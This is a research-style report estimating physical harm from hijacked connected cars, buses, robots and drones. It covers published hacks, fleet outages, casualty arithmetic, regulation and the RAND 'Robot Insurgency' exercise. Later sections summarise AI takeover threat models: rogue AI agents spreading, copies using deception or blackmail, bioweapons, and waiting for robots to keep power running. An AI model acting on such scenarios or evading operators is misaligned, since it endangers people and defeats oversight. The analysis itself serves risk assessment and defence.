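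### Cars: many within reach, few under control

| Case | Cars within reach | What the researchers could do | Steering or braking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | 1.4 million recalled | Interfere with engine, brakes and steering | Yes |
| Kia, 2024 | Model years after 2013, total unknown | Unlock and start | No |
| Subaru, 2024 | All connected Subarus in three countries | Start, stop, lock and locate | No |
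| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | 2020 model, starting from nearby | Steer, brake and record sound | Yes |
| Two unnamed brands, 2026 | Any customer's connected car on the affected servers | Unlock, start, stop and locate | No |
| Volkswagen ID.4, 2026 | Hundreds of thousands, each from nearby | Run heating, wipers and sunroof; record sound | No |
| Add-on Bluetooth systems | Over 2 million, through malicious phone apps | Unlock, immobilise and start | No |

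The Jeep is the only car in the table with a flaw that let attackers both reach many vehicles and control their motion. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked into a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system while a journalist was driving it. They cut the power on a motorway and later disabled the brakes at low speed, but they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles with the vulnerable system, though the researchers never took control of more than a few.

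The Nissan Leaf shows that a route from the entertainment system to the wheels could still exist in a much newer car. Jeffrey, in *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely*, rates the danger as low because the attack worked on one model and needed some action by the user, and because the researchers told Nissan before they published. He also argues that remote control is of little use to someone who can't see the road, except to cause random harm. That exception matters a great deal for a forecast of physical harm. A robotaxi would also remove the problem of not seeing the road, because it has cameras on every side.

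The server cases have much wider reach. Curry, in *Hacking Subaru*, reports that in November 2024 he and Shubham Shah gained access to every customer's connected car in the United States, Canada and Japan. They needed only a number plate to find a particular car. They could also see where each car had been over the past year to within five metres, which would help someone plan an attack on a particular person even without control of the steering. Flaws in Kia's systems let an intruder become an extra user of a car in about half a minute, according to VicOne's *Now-Patched Kia Vulnerabilities Could Have Allowed Remote Control*.

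Shah and Curry found a similar weakness at two more brands in early 2026. They could have opened a session for any customer on the affected servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*. They then unlocked and started a test car with its owner beside it. Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password* reports that their access gave them the same remote control as the owner's app. iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* describes one carmaker with two brands, while the other accounts describe two carmakers, but in all three, many owners depended on a single login system.

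These researchers tested only cars they owned or had permission to use. They did not demonstrate control of the steering, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that an attacker couldn't gain it, because an honest researcher who has proved the point has little reason to go further into a live system. The lack of steering control is consistent with how the apps work, though.

The brands in the 2026 case fixed their servers about two hours after the report. Volkswagen took 18 months to start updating its cars, according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*. Owners of the add-on Bluetooth systems must install the fix by hand, according to *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*. So the flaws with the widest reach can be the fastest to fix, if someone honest finds them first. Neither write-up on the 2026 case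 mentions whether the researchers looked for signs of earlier misuse.

PCA Cyber Security, which found the Volkswagen flaws, counted 345 new automotive vulnerabilities in one quarter. Such totals are a poor measure of physical danger, because a flaw that exposes a driver's contacts counts the same as one that gives an attacker access to the brakes.

### Robots and buses

Intruders have gained fuller control of robots, mostly small ones. Sammy Azdoufal gained control of 6,700 DJI vacuums when he only wanted to drive his own with a games controller. Sims explains in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that DJI's servers gave Azdoufal's home-made app access to other people's devices in 24 countries, and that he could steer the robots and look through their cameras. The vacuums are harmless, but servers that checked permissions as badly for full-size humanoids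 would expose dangerous machines to intruders.

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) summarises more serious flaws that security researchers found in Unitree's robots. Recorded Future sells security intelligence, so it has an interest in the subject, but the findings come from other people's published work. One flaw let outsiders control the four-legged Go1 over the internet if the owner had kept the default password. Another affected several models, including the full-size H1 humanoid, and let anyone within radio range take complete control. A compromised robot could then pass the attack to others nearby.

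How far such an attack spreads depends on R, the average number of other robots that each infected robot infects. If R is below 1, one infected robot leads to about 1/(1 − R) infected robots in total, so an R of 0.5 gives two. If R is above 1, the attack usually keeps spreading until it runs out of robots in range. Most of the world's 50,000 to 70,000 humanoids are probably too far from others of the same make for an attack to spread this way, but a warehouse with 100 identical robots would be at risk.

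Misleading text can also redirect a machine without anyone hacking into it. Recorded Future describes tests in which words placed in view of the cameras changed how AI systems drove a car or landed a drone. Each sign affects only the machines that pass it, so m stays high.

Malicious use has been rare and mostly unpleasant rather than dangerous. A remote hacker made Ecovacs vacuums shout racial slurs in their owners' homes. Dmitry Kurbatov of the security firm Positive Technologies told SecurityWeek in 2019 that the known car hacks were well-organised laboratory tests. Researchers also carried out the car hacks in the table.

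With buses, the concern is that the maker itself has remote access. Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a new Yutong bus from China and a three-year-old Dutch VDL bus inside a mountain to block outside signals. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the Yutong could receive updates over the air but the VDL couldn't. Yutong could also reach its bus's control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable.

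Some reports exaggerated this result. *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (electrive, 2025) corrects a German claim that 850 Norwegian buses could be controlled from China. According to Fortune (2025), Ruter, which has more than 100 Yutong buses, says nobody can drive them remotely. It didn't report any attempt by Yutong to interfere with them. Yutong says it uses vehicle data only for maintenance and service.

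Yutong has exported nearly 110,000 buses, according to Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*, but Ruter tested only one of them, and older models may lack the link. The Danish transport company Movia says any electric vehicle with online access could in principle have the same problem. A Danish review found no documented weakness specific to Chinese buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reports in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that Movia still plans to tighten its security.

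Losing many buses at once could hurt people even if none crashed. In the Helsinki region, roughly half the buses are electric and half of those are Yutongs, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja*. If all the Yutongs had the link, a single command could take about a quarter of the region's buses out of service. The authorities would reportedly use those buses to evacuate people in an emergency.

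### Fleets that stopped without an attacker

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan. The police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a column by 数智研究社 (2026), says several drivers ran into the back of stopped robotaxis.

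According to the column, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud, which triggered a programmed stop. That is plausible, and a customer-service employee told one passenger there was a network fault. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports that Baidu still hadn't published a cause when it partly restored the service in August. Estimates of Baidu's fleet in Wuhan range from hundreds of cars to more than 1,000, the figure in Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. If the fleet had 1,000 cars, at least a tenth of them stopped, since at least 100 cars did.

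Average reliability figures can hide this danger. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping on a given day. An average of one car stops per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, a day with 100 stopped cars will practically never happen. If they all have the same cause, all 1,000 cars stop together on average one day in 1,000, and none stop on the other days.

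An event outside the vehicles can also affect many of them at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped. It is reasonable for one car to stop when its software can't determine how to proceed, but a hundred cars stopping together can block roads that ambulances need.

### What AI changes for an attacker

AI mainly lowers F, the work of finding a method. It has already helped in two of the cases above. Azdoufal wrote his vacuum app with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Shah used an OpenAI model for one step of the car-account break-in after his own attempts failed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Auto connesse*. AI does much less to reduce m when the attacker has to stand near each machine.

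In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) try to estimate how AI affects the risk from worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. They think the hardest part of making one is developing an "elite exploit", a method that works on widely used software, needs no action by the victim and gives extensive control. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya used such exploits, which had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. They estimate that the risk from such worms would rise three- to fivefold if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months.

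Their survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round, and it concerned damage to data. A worm in cars would face more obstacles, because carmakers use different software and it would still have to get from the modem to the brakes. The median expert expected AI to provide this skill in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now think it will probably come sooner, because AI models became much better at developing exploits in 2026.

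The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies test models for skills of this kind. A test with the safeguards switched off measures what a model can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

The median respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected such safeguards to reduce the risk, although skilled attackers could probably bypass them. They also expected some benefit from giving vetted defenders a new model four months before everyone else, but several respondents doubted that four months was enough. It would have been too short for Volkswagen, which took 18 months to start updating its cars.

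The same skills could help an AI system enter a carmaker's servers against its operators' wishes. Whether it could get from there to the brakes depends on the car.

### Barriers inside the machine

Carmakers can put a gateway between the entertainment system and the safety-critical network, and program it to let through only a short list of harmless messages. The flaws in the Nissan Leaf included poor filtering between its internal networks. In an ordinary car, a good gateway can block every steering command from the entertainment system. It is less useful in a robotaxi, where the driving computer normally sends steering commands, because an intruder who takes over that computer can send them by the same route.

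Ruter found the Yutong bus easy to isolate because only one path led from outside to its critical systems. Ruter is adding firewalls and a delay that lets its staff inspect updates before they reach the bus. Its experts compare today's buses to cars from 2016 and warn that the next generation, with more driver assistance, will be harder to secure.

A physical limit in the actuator holds even if an intruder controls all the software. A delivery robot whose motor and gears can't move it faster than walking pace will stay slow whatever command it receives. Cars can't be limited this way because they need strong brakes and motorway speeds in normal use. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* argues for hardware limits and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI. It offers no tests, but the reasoning is sound for machines that can do their job with little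 force.

Factory arms and warehouse robots usually have an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors. This works well for a machine that is safe without power, but a drone would fall, a humanoid would probably topple, and a by-wire car could lose its steering. Someone also has to be close enough to press the button. One supervisor can stop a single faulty carrier, but may not be able to stop 100 in time unless one switch cuts power to the whole area.

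For robotaxis, the most useful safeguard against an outage is software that can drive without a connection. In June, China completed a draft of a mandatory standard that addresses the problem seen in Wuhan by requiring the car's own system to respond sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This ability wouldn't stop a car from following a false command it had already received. It could also make a hijacked fleet harder to halt, because the operator could no longer stop the cars by cutting the network. A reasonable compromise would be a car that drives to a safe place and parks after a few minutes offline.

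### Would a disconnect switch help?

Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, proposed in 2019 that every car have a switch to disconnect it from the internet. David Barzilai of Karamba Security, a company that sells hardening for car controllers, replied in SecurityWeek that attackers could hack the switch too. He recommended hardening the controllers instead.

His objection applies to a touchscreen button, because the attacker may control the software that carries out the request. It doesn't apply to a physical switch that cuts power to the modem, because software can't close a circuit that a person has opened by hand. The switch disconnects the car as long as there is no second modem on another circuit.

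Consumer Watchdog itself pointed out that malicious software can enter a car weeks before an attack and wait for a set date, so disconnecting the car on that day would not stop it. Even if the attack needed a live connection, most drivers would disconnect the car too late. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to notice a problem and find the switch.

The switch is more useful before an attack. Some Finnish bus operators have already disconnected their Yutong buses, which ends remote diagnostics and may complicate warranty repairs. Private owners who disconnected their cars would also miss security updates, and SecurityWeek argues that the only alternative to online updates is frequent recalls of potentially millions of cars. A physical switch therefore suits a bus company that can inspect updates and install them at the depot. Disconnecting a robotaxi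 might cause the kind of stop that passengers feared in Wuhan.

### What the rules require

The rules apply mostly to new machines, and some of them restrict where a product comes from without requiring it to be secure.

| Rule | What it covers | Main requirement | When it applies | Machines already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, trucks and buses | Makers must manage cyber risks and respond to attacks | In the EU, new types from July 2022 and all new vehicles from July 2024 | Older vehicles exempt |
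| UN Regulation 156 | Road vehicles that can receive software updates | Makers must protect and record updates | Same EU dates | Older vehicles exempt |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Passenger vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | No connectivity or driving software linked to China or Russia; later, no such connectivity hardware | Software from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 | Unaffected |
| US limits on foreign drones | New foreign models and key components | No radio approval, and so no import or sale | Since December 2025 | May keep flying |
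| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products, including many robots but not cars | Secure design, security updates and reports of attacks | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | Only the reporting duty, unless substantially modified |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Robots and other machinery, but not cars | Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks | January 2027 | Exempt unless substantially modified |

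Regulation 155 applies to the maker as well as the vehicle. An approval authority checks how the company finds risks, controls its suppliers and watches for attacks, and its certificate lasts at most three years. The regulation also covers threats to the servers that support the vehicles, where researchers found the Kia and Subaru flaws. The United States doesn't apply the regulation. China has had its own mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates since January 2026.

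Regulation 156 requires makers to ensure that updates are authentic and that a vehicle returns to its previous version or a safe state if an update fails. These requirements address tampering and interrupted installations, but a badly written update that the maker has signed can still install without error.

If new vehicles replace 6% of the fleet a year, those sold from July 2024 will make up at most 75% of it at the end of 2036. The rest will be older cars, though many of them will have no connection or only a simple one.

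The American vehicle rule addresses the fear that a foreign government could order a company to misuse its access. It doesn't cover ordinary security flaws in American, Japanese or Korean cars, so it wouldn't have prevented the Jeep, Subaru or Kia cases. Its weight limit also excludes city buses.

The limits on foreign drones have the same weakness. DJI, the largest drone maker, sued in February 2026, arguing that the limits unfairly restrict its American business, SlashGear reports. The limits could change the stock of drones in use faster than a rule for cars would change the stock of cars, since drones last only about three years. But models with existing approval can stay on sale, which will slow the change.

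The two European laws for other products overlap. The World Economic Forum counts more than 30 safety and cybersecurity standards for AI-driven machines and says makers lack a common technical guide to them. The Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates for at least five years in most cases, which may cover the whole life of a humanoid but not of a factory arm. European factories can keep using their existing robots under the older rules until those machines wear out.

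## How many people a compromised fleet could hurt

An attacker who got past all these barriers would still have to use the machines to injure people. The few published estimates of that harm are for cars. The most alarming one comes from the advocacy group that proposed the disconnect switch.

### Three thousand deaths at rush hour

In Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch* (2019), an attacker spends weeks or months infecting cars with a program that later disables their brakes and airbags during the evening rush hour. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

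- The program infects 80% of the vulnerable cars.
- At rush hour, 7% of cars are on the road.
- Of the infected cars on the road, 80% crash.
- One person dies for every 200 crashes, as in ordinary American traffic.

Together these give

0.8 × 0.07 × 0.8 ÷ 200 = 0.000224

deaths per vulnerable car, or one death for about every 4,500 cars. Consumer Watchdog considers an attack on 3 million cars, roughly what a top carmaker sells in the United States in a year. About 168,000 infected cars would be on the road, 134,000 of them would crash, and about 670 people would die.

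To reach the published figure of 3,000 deaths, Consumer Watchdog also assumes a higher death rate of one per 1,000 cars. It argues that disabled airbags, malicious steering and overwhelmed ambulance services could raise the toll to this rate, which it calls reasonable but doesn't derive. The assumption multiplies the estimated deaths by 4.5 and implies one death for every 45 crashes.

The lower figure of 670 has better support, because rush-hour traffic is often slow and a driver who loses the brakes can usually still steer. Crashes without airbags would certainly be deadlier, however, and nobody has tested the other assumptions either.

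| Change to the calculation | Deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 670 |
| One death per 45 crashes | 3,000 |
| Five model years of cars, or 15 million | 3,400 |
| Only 20% of infected cars on the road crash | 170 |
| Only 1% of cars are on the road, as late at night | 100 |
| Only 1% of vulnerable cars are infected | 8 |

The higher death rate contributes most to the published figure. In a real attack, the share of cars infected would probably matter more, because it could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

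Consumer Watchdog thinks several model years could share a flaw, since carmakers redesign a model only every four to six years. It also thinks an attack that works on one make would probably fail on others, and no carmaker has as much as a fifth of the American market. Killing 1,000 people would require a flaw shared by about 4.5 million cars at the ordinary death rate, or 1 million at the higher one.

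The calculation differs for robotaxis because a larger share of them are on the road at once. If half of Waymo's 4,488 cars were driving and the other assumptions stayed the same, an attack on the fleet would kill about 7 people, or 32 at the higher death rate. Killing 1,000 people would take a fleet of 625,000 cars, or 140,000 at the higher rate. BCG's base case for 2035 is 1.32 million robotaxis across all operators, so one company's fleet could be large enough by then.

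### Stopping cars without steering them

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) examines an attack in which the hacked cars stop. An attacker could do this without controlling the steering, either by sending a command that cuts the engine or by triggering a false alarm that makes the car's own software stop it.

The researchers, most of them at Georgia Tech, simulated traffic car by car. Each car speeds up or brakes depending on its distance from the car in front and how fast the gap is closing. It changes lanes if that brings it and its neighbours closer to their target speeds. After 100 seconds, randomly chosen cars stop dead, and the others try to get round them.

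On a three-lane road, traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the simulations. The simulations covered everything from no hacked cars to all of them, so this figure isn't the chance that a real attack would stop traffic.

An ordinary jam builds up gradually behind an obstacle, but in the simulated attack a road closes as soon as stopped cars happen to stand nearly side by side across every lane. Physicists call it percolation when separate obstacles join into a barrier that spans a whole system. Vivek and colleagues assume that a driver can't weave between two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart along the road.

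Suppose six cars stop at random in each lane of a two-lane road 1 km long. There are 36 ways to pair a car in one lane with a car in the other, and each pair has a 2.8% chance of being close enough to block the road. The chance that at least one pair does so is

1 − (1 − 0.028)³⁶ ≈ 0.64

Adding a third lane with six more stopped cars lowers the chance to about 15%, because three cars now have to line up. The formula closely matched the simulations and matched tests that used the recorded positions of real cars on American roads.

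Vivek and colleagues then applied the same idea to a map of Manhattan, closing each street at random according to its chance of being blocked. When few streets are closed, drivers can find a way round. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the blocked streets split the city into disconnected areas, and people in one area can no longer drive to a hospital in another. That many stopped cars is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets bumper to bumper, or 30% of the cars there in moderate traffic.

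Each of the four largest carmakers accounts for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Stopping one maker's cars at rush hour had a more than 40% chance of splitting the city, and stopping two makers' cars, about 20% of the total, had a more than 95% chance. Consumer Watchdog says the study shows that an attack on a single make would "probably" disrupt the whole city, which slightly overstates the result.

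Smaller attacks can still close a neighbourhood. Stopping 2,500 cars left over 95% of Manhattan's streets open, but in one simulation it blocked more than 70% of the roads just south of Central Park. A robotaxi company could have 2,500 cars in one city within a few years. A fleet can also stop without an attacker, as happened on a smaller scale in Wuhan.

The study doesn't estimate deaths. Some people would die in rear-end collisions, and others because an ambulance or fire engine came too late. The number would depend on how long the streets stayed blocked, but the map analysis leaves every stopped car where it is. In practice, people would push some of them aside, and ambulances could use the pavement in places. The results also can't be compared with a real event, because New York has never had more than about 30 crashes at once.

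Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. If a city had 20 networks, each serving 5% of its connected cars, breaking into one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city.

### Why an attack runs out of machines

Consumer Watchdog's figures put 93% of American cars in parking spaces even at rush hour. Few private cars can pull out of a space and into traffic on their own, so an attacker can mostly use only those already moving. A serious crash usually disables a car, so each car can hurt people about once. The harm therefore depends on how many vehicles are moving when the attack begins, and controlling them for longer adds little.

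People would also leave the roads. If half of the remaining drivers pulled over every ten minutes once the news spread, only one in 64 would still be driving after an hour. An attack that spread slowly from car to car would soon have few moving cars left to reach, and owners who disconnected their cars in time would escape it. Pulling over or disconnecting would not help much if the attack started everywhere in the same minute.

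Drones and robots run out of battery sooner than cars. A small drone typically flies for about half an hour and a humanoid robot works for a few hours, while an electric car can drive for several hours. Staff could refuse to recharge a hijacked machine, but this protection weakens as depots automate charging.

### What a single driver can do

A vehicle can do much more harm when its driver aims it at a crowd. In Nice in July 2016, a man drove a 19-tonne truck along a crowded promenade and killed 86 people. A driver in the Chinese city of Zhuhai killed 35 people in November 2024, and another killed 14 in New Orleans on 1 January 2025. These attacks are among the worst, and many others kill at most two people.

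The New Orleans driver killed as many people as die, on average, in 2,800 ordinary American crashes. Twelve attacks as deadly as the one in Nice would kill more than 1,000 people. So a few dozen heavy trucks that an attacker could steer might be more dangerous than a million cars with disabled brakes.

A hijacked fleet would probably do much less harm per vehicle than these drivers did. The drivers chose crowded places in advance, whereas most driverless trucks travel between depots or stay on private land. Robotaxis drive near crowds, but they are far lighter than the truck in Nice. Police could close streets and disperse crowds after the first reports, although this would help little if all the attacks began at the same time.

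### A committee that didn't know its attacker

A government's response could add to the harm or reduce it. RAND explored this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes. RAND ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

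Each run lasted two hours. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

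The attacker's identity mattered because the best responses to different attackers conflicted:

| Suspected attacker | What participants wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and mobilise to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

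The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies, some of which are abroad, that made and ran them. Some participants thought the machines would need physical shutdown switches, because a hijacked machine might ignore a command. When two groups discussed what to tell the public, some members wanted to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

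In the second turn, ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far.

The exercise is weak evidence about how many people machines could kill, since its designers chose the death toll of 26 and told the players that the AI had spread. It is better evidence about how confusion over who is responsible for an attack could lead to more deaths. About 100 people die on American roads on an ordinary day, roughly four times the toll in the exercise, but a war with China over a misattributed attack could kill vastly more.

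### Does a hostile AI need robots?

RAND's second turn assumes an AI that can already control machines worldwide. People who study the risk disagree about whether a hostile AI would need that many machines, or any.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes Understanding AI, argues that an AI depends on people because it has no body. When a reader challenged him, he asked what an AI would do with a trillion dollars and the labour of a million workers. He argued that it couldn't simply build factories for killer robots, because it would need permits and local officials would want to meet whoever was in charge. Workers would also realise what they were making, and some would report it. A reply in another Understanding AI discussion adds that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and meet face to face, and that an AI starts with no friends.

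Lee's argument depends on capable robots remaining scarce. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he puts the chance of a self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years. Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of AI progress, thinks there will more likely than not be one within ten years.

The robot forecasts are closer to Lee's view. The middle scenario has 5 million humanoids in 2035, compared with roughly 3.6 billion human workers. Even if each robot ran day and night and did the work of three people, the robots could replace only about 0.4% of human labour. Other machines would do some of the work, and AI could speed up robot production, but the gap is very large. The gap matters much less for smaller attacks, because a hijacked fleet could kill a thousand people even if it couldn't run a power station.

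In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, doubts that an AI's lack of a body offers much protection, because it could take over existing machines, including self-driving cars, or build its own fleet. Other writers argue that ordinary drones and robots would be enough to defeat humanity. In their scenario, rival countries hand their factories and armies to AI because they fear falling behind, and the AI later turns the machines on people.

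If each of the roughly 460,000 attack drones that Ukraine may have in stock killed one person, the toll would slightly exceed a year's homicides worldwide but amount to only 0.006% of humanity. If each of 5 million humanoids killed ten people, the toll would be 50 million, or 0.6%. Both figures greatly overstate what an attacker could do, because many machines would be switched off or out of reach and people would fight back. Machines in the numbers forecast for 2036 could cause a massacre, but they couldn't defeat humanity unless automated factories kept replacing them.

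Holden Karnofsky thinks the number of AI copies matters more than the number of robots. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), he estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and get people to help them through payment, deception or blackmail. They could also operate machines remotely or develop biological weapons. He assumes for the sake of argument that the copies would work together against humanity, and leaves open whether they would.

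An attack with a pathogen needs few robots or none, because a disease spreads by itself. Forecasts of machine numbers are therefore almost no help in estimating the likelihood of such an attack. Lee's objection is also weaker here than against a robot army, since the AI might need only a few helpers who didn't know the purpose of their work. The AI would still have to find them and avoid detection.

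Robots would matter more after such an attack. If most people died, power stations would fail and nobody would make new chips, so an AI would need robots to do both jobs if it was to keep running. Some writers think a few robots could start rebuilding with salvaged parts. Others expect the robots to wear out long before they could rebuild anything as complicated as a chip factory.

An AI that didn't care about its own survival could attack without any robots, but one that did would have a reason to wait until robots could replace the people who maintain its power supply and hardware. Robots able to do that work could therefore raise the risk even if they never injured anyone.

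## The share of dangerous machines that need no operator by 2036

About 5.5 million dangerous machines, or roughly 0.3% of the world's total, now work without an operator. Six in seven of these are industrial robot arms. By the end of 2036, about 19 million dangerous machines will probably work without an operator, or slightly more than 1% of the total.

### Fast growth from a small start

If the number of industrial robots grows by 9% a year, ten years take it from 5 million to

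5 million × 1.09¹⁰ ≈ 11.8 million

If the number of driverless cars starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, ten years take it to

10,000 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.2 million

Driverless cars would then be nearly as numerous as the robots, but they would still make up only 0.7% of a fleet of 1.5 billion. Four more years of doubling would bring them to 11%. In the last of those years, carmakers would have to add 82 million driverless vehicles, nearly as many as the 87.7 million light vehicles of all kinds sold in 2025, according to Inovev's *Thermal vehicles sales reached 63 million units worldwide in 2025*. The doubling would therefore have to slow at about the time driverless cars became a significant share of the fleet.

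Even the 9% growth in industrial robots looks slightly optimistic. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. For the stock to grow by 9% a year on those numbers, only 200,000 to 225,000 robots could leave service each year. Factories were installing about 400,000 a year by 2017, and as those robots wear out, retirements should rise well above 225,000 a year.

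### The combined forecast

In the table, (s) marks figures taken from a published count or forecast, or calculated from one by simple arithmetic, and (a) marks assumptions and figures that depend on them. The last three columns count, in millions, only the dangerous machines that need no operator at the end of 2036.

| Machine | In use today | Dangerous share | Operator-free share today | Slow | Middle | Fast |
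|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 12,000 (s) | 100% (a) | Nearly 100% (a) | 0.7 (s) | 1.5 (s) | 6 (s) |
| Other road vehicles | 1.6 billion (s) | 100% (a) | Almost 0% (s) | 0.1 (a) | 2 (a) | 20 (a) |
| Tractors, mining and building machines | 50 million (a) | 100% (a) | 0.02% (a) | 0.05 (a) | 0.1 (a) | 1 (a) |
| Heavy civil drones | 500,000 (s) | 100% (a) | Under 1% (a) | 0.05 (a) | 0.2 (a) | 1 (a) |
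| Industrial arms | 5 million (s) | 95% (a) | Nearly 100% (a) | 9 (a) | 10.5 (a) | 12.4 (a) |
| Mobile robots in warehouses and factories | 1.5 million (a) | 50% (a) | Nearly 100% (a) | 1.5 (a) | 2 (a) | 4 (a) |
| Humanoids | 60,000 (s) | 33% (a) | At most 15% (a) | 0.2 (a) | 2.6 (a) | 17 (a) |
| **Total** | | | | **11.6** | **18.9** | **61.4** |
| **Share of about 1.7 billion dangerous machines** | | | | **0.7%** | **1.1%** | **3.6%** |

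Mercer's *It only takes one number* attributes the figure of 1.6 billion road vehicles to S&P Global Mobility. *How Many Cars Are There In The World?*, by the marketing firm Hedges & Company, projects 1.738 billion for 2027. Using that figure would lower the middle share only to 1.0%.

The slow robotaxi figure is the low end of BCG's range for 2035. The middle figure, 1.53 million robotaxis, is the only forecast here for 2036. The research firm Berg Insight published it in October, according to Malinga's *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (2026). The fast figure, for 2035, comes from Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026). Two other forecasts fall between the middle and fast figures: over 3 million in 2035 from the bank Macquarie, according to Gasgoo's *Macquarie*, and 3.6 million from Counterpoint Research's *Global robotaxi vehicle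 sales and services market forecast*.

Goldman's forecast relies heavily on China, where the bank expects 3.1 million robotaxis in 2035, more than three times BCG's base case. The Miami Herald reports that Goldman expected 14,000 there by the end of 2026. That already looks too high, because Pony.ai's target, Goldman's own estimate for WeRide and the likely size of Apollo Go's fleet add up to about 8,000.

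For humanoids, the table extends the three earlier scenarios to 2036. It assumes that half the robots are full-size and that 50%, 80% or 95% of them work without an operator. Goldman Sachs now forecasts 6.5 million humanoids by 2035, according to *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* (Darth Sahara, 2026). That is about four times the middle scenario if it means sales in 2035 alone, but close to the middle scenario if it means all the humanoids built by then.

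The figures for privately owned driverless cars are the least certain. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* forecasts that assisted cars, rather than autonomous ones, will dominate new private vehicles through 2035 and beyond. The middle figure of 2 million fits that forecast, since it is about 0.2% of the vehicles carmakers will sell in ten years.

### Three shares that people confuse

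Software control, the loss of mechanical fallback and the absence of an operator are spreading at very different speeds.

| Share of dangerous machines at the end of 2036 | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can command motion | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| No mechanical fallback for steering or movement | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| No operator | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| No operator, leaving out industrial arms | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

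The top row is an assumption. Nearly all American cars will have stability control by 2036, but the rest of the world will still have many older cars and simple tractors. The mechanical fallback row adds robots and heavy drones to the earlier steer-by-wire estimates of 5% to 15% of road vehicles.

In the middle case, software can move 80% of dangerous machines, about 70 times the 1.1% that work without an operator. People can quote the first figure to argue that the danger is already here, or the second to dismiss it. Most of the machines that software can move have a driver who can brake, and in most of those, pressing the pedal still pushes brake fluid.

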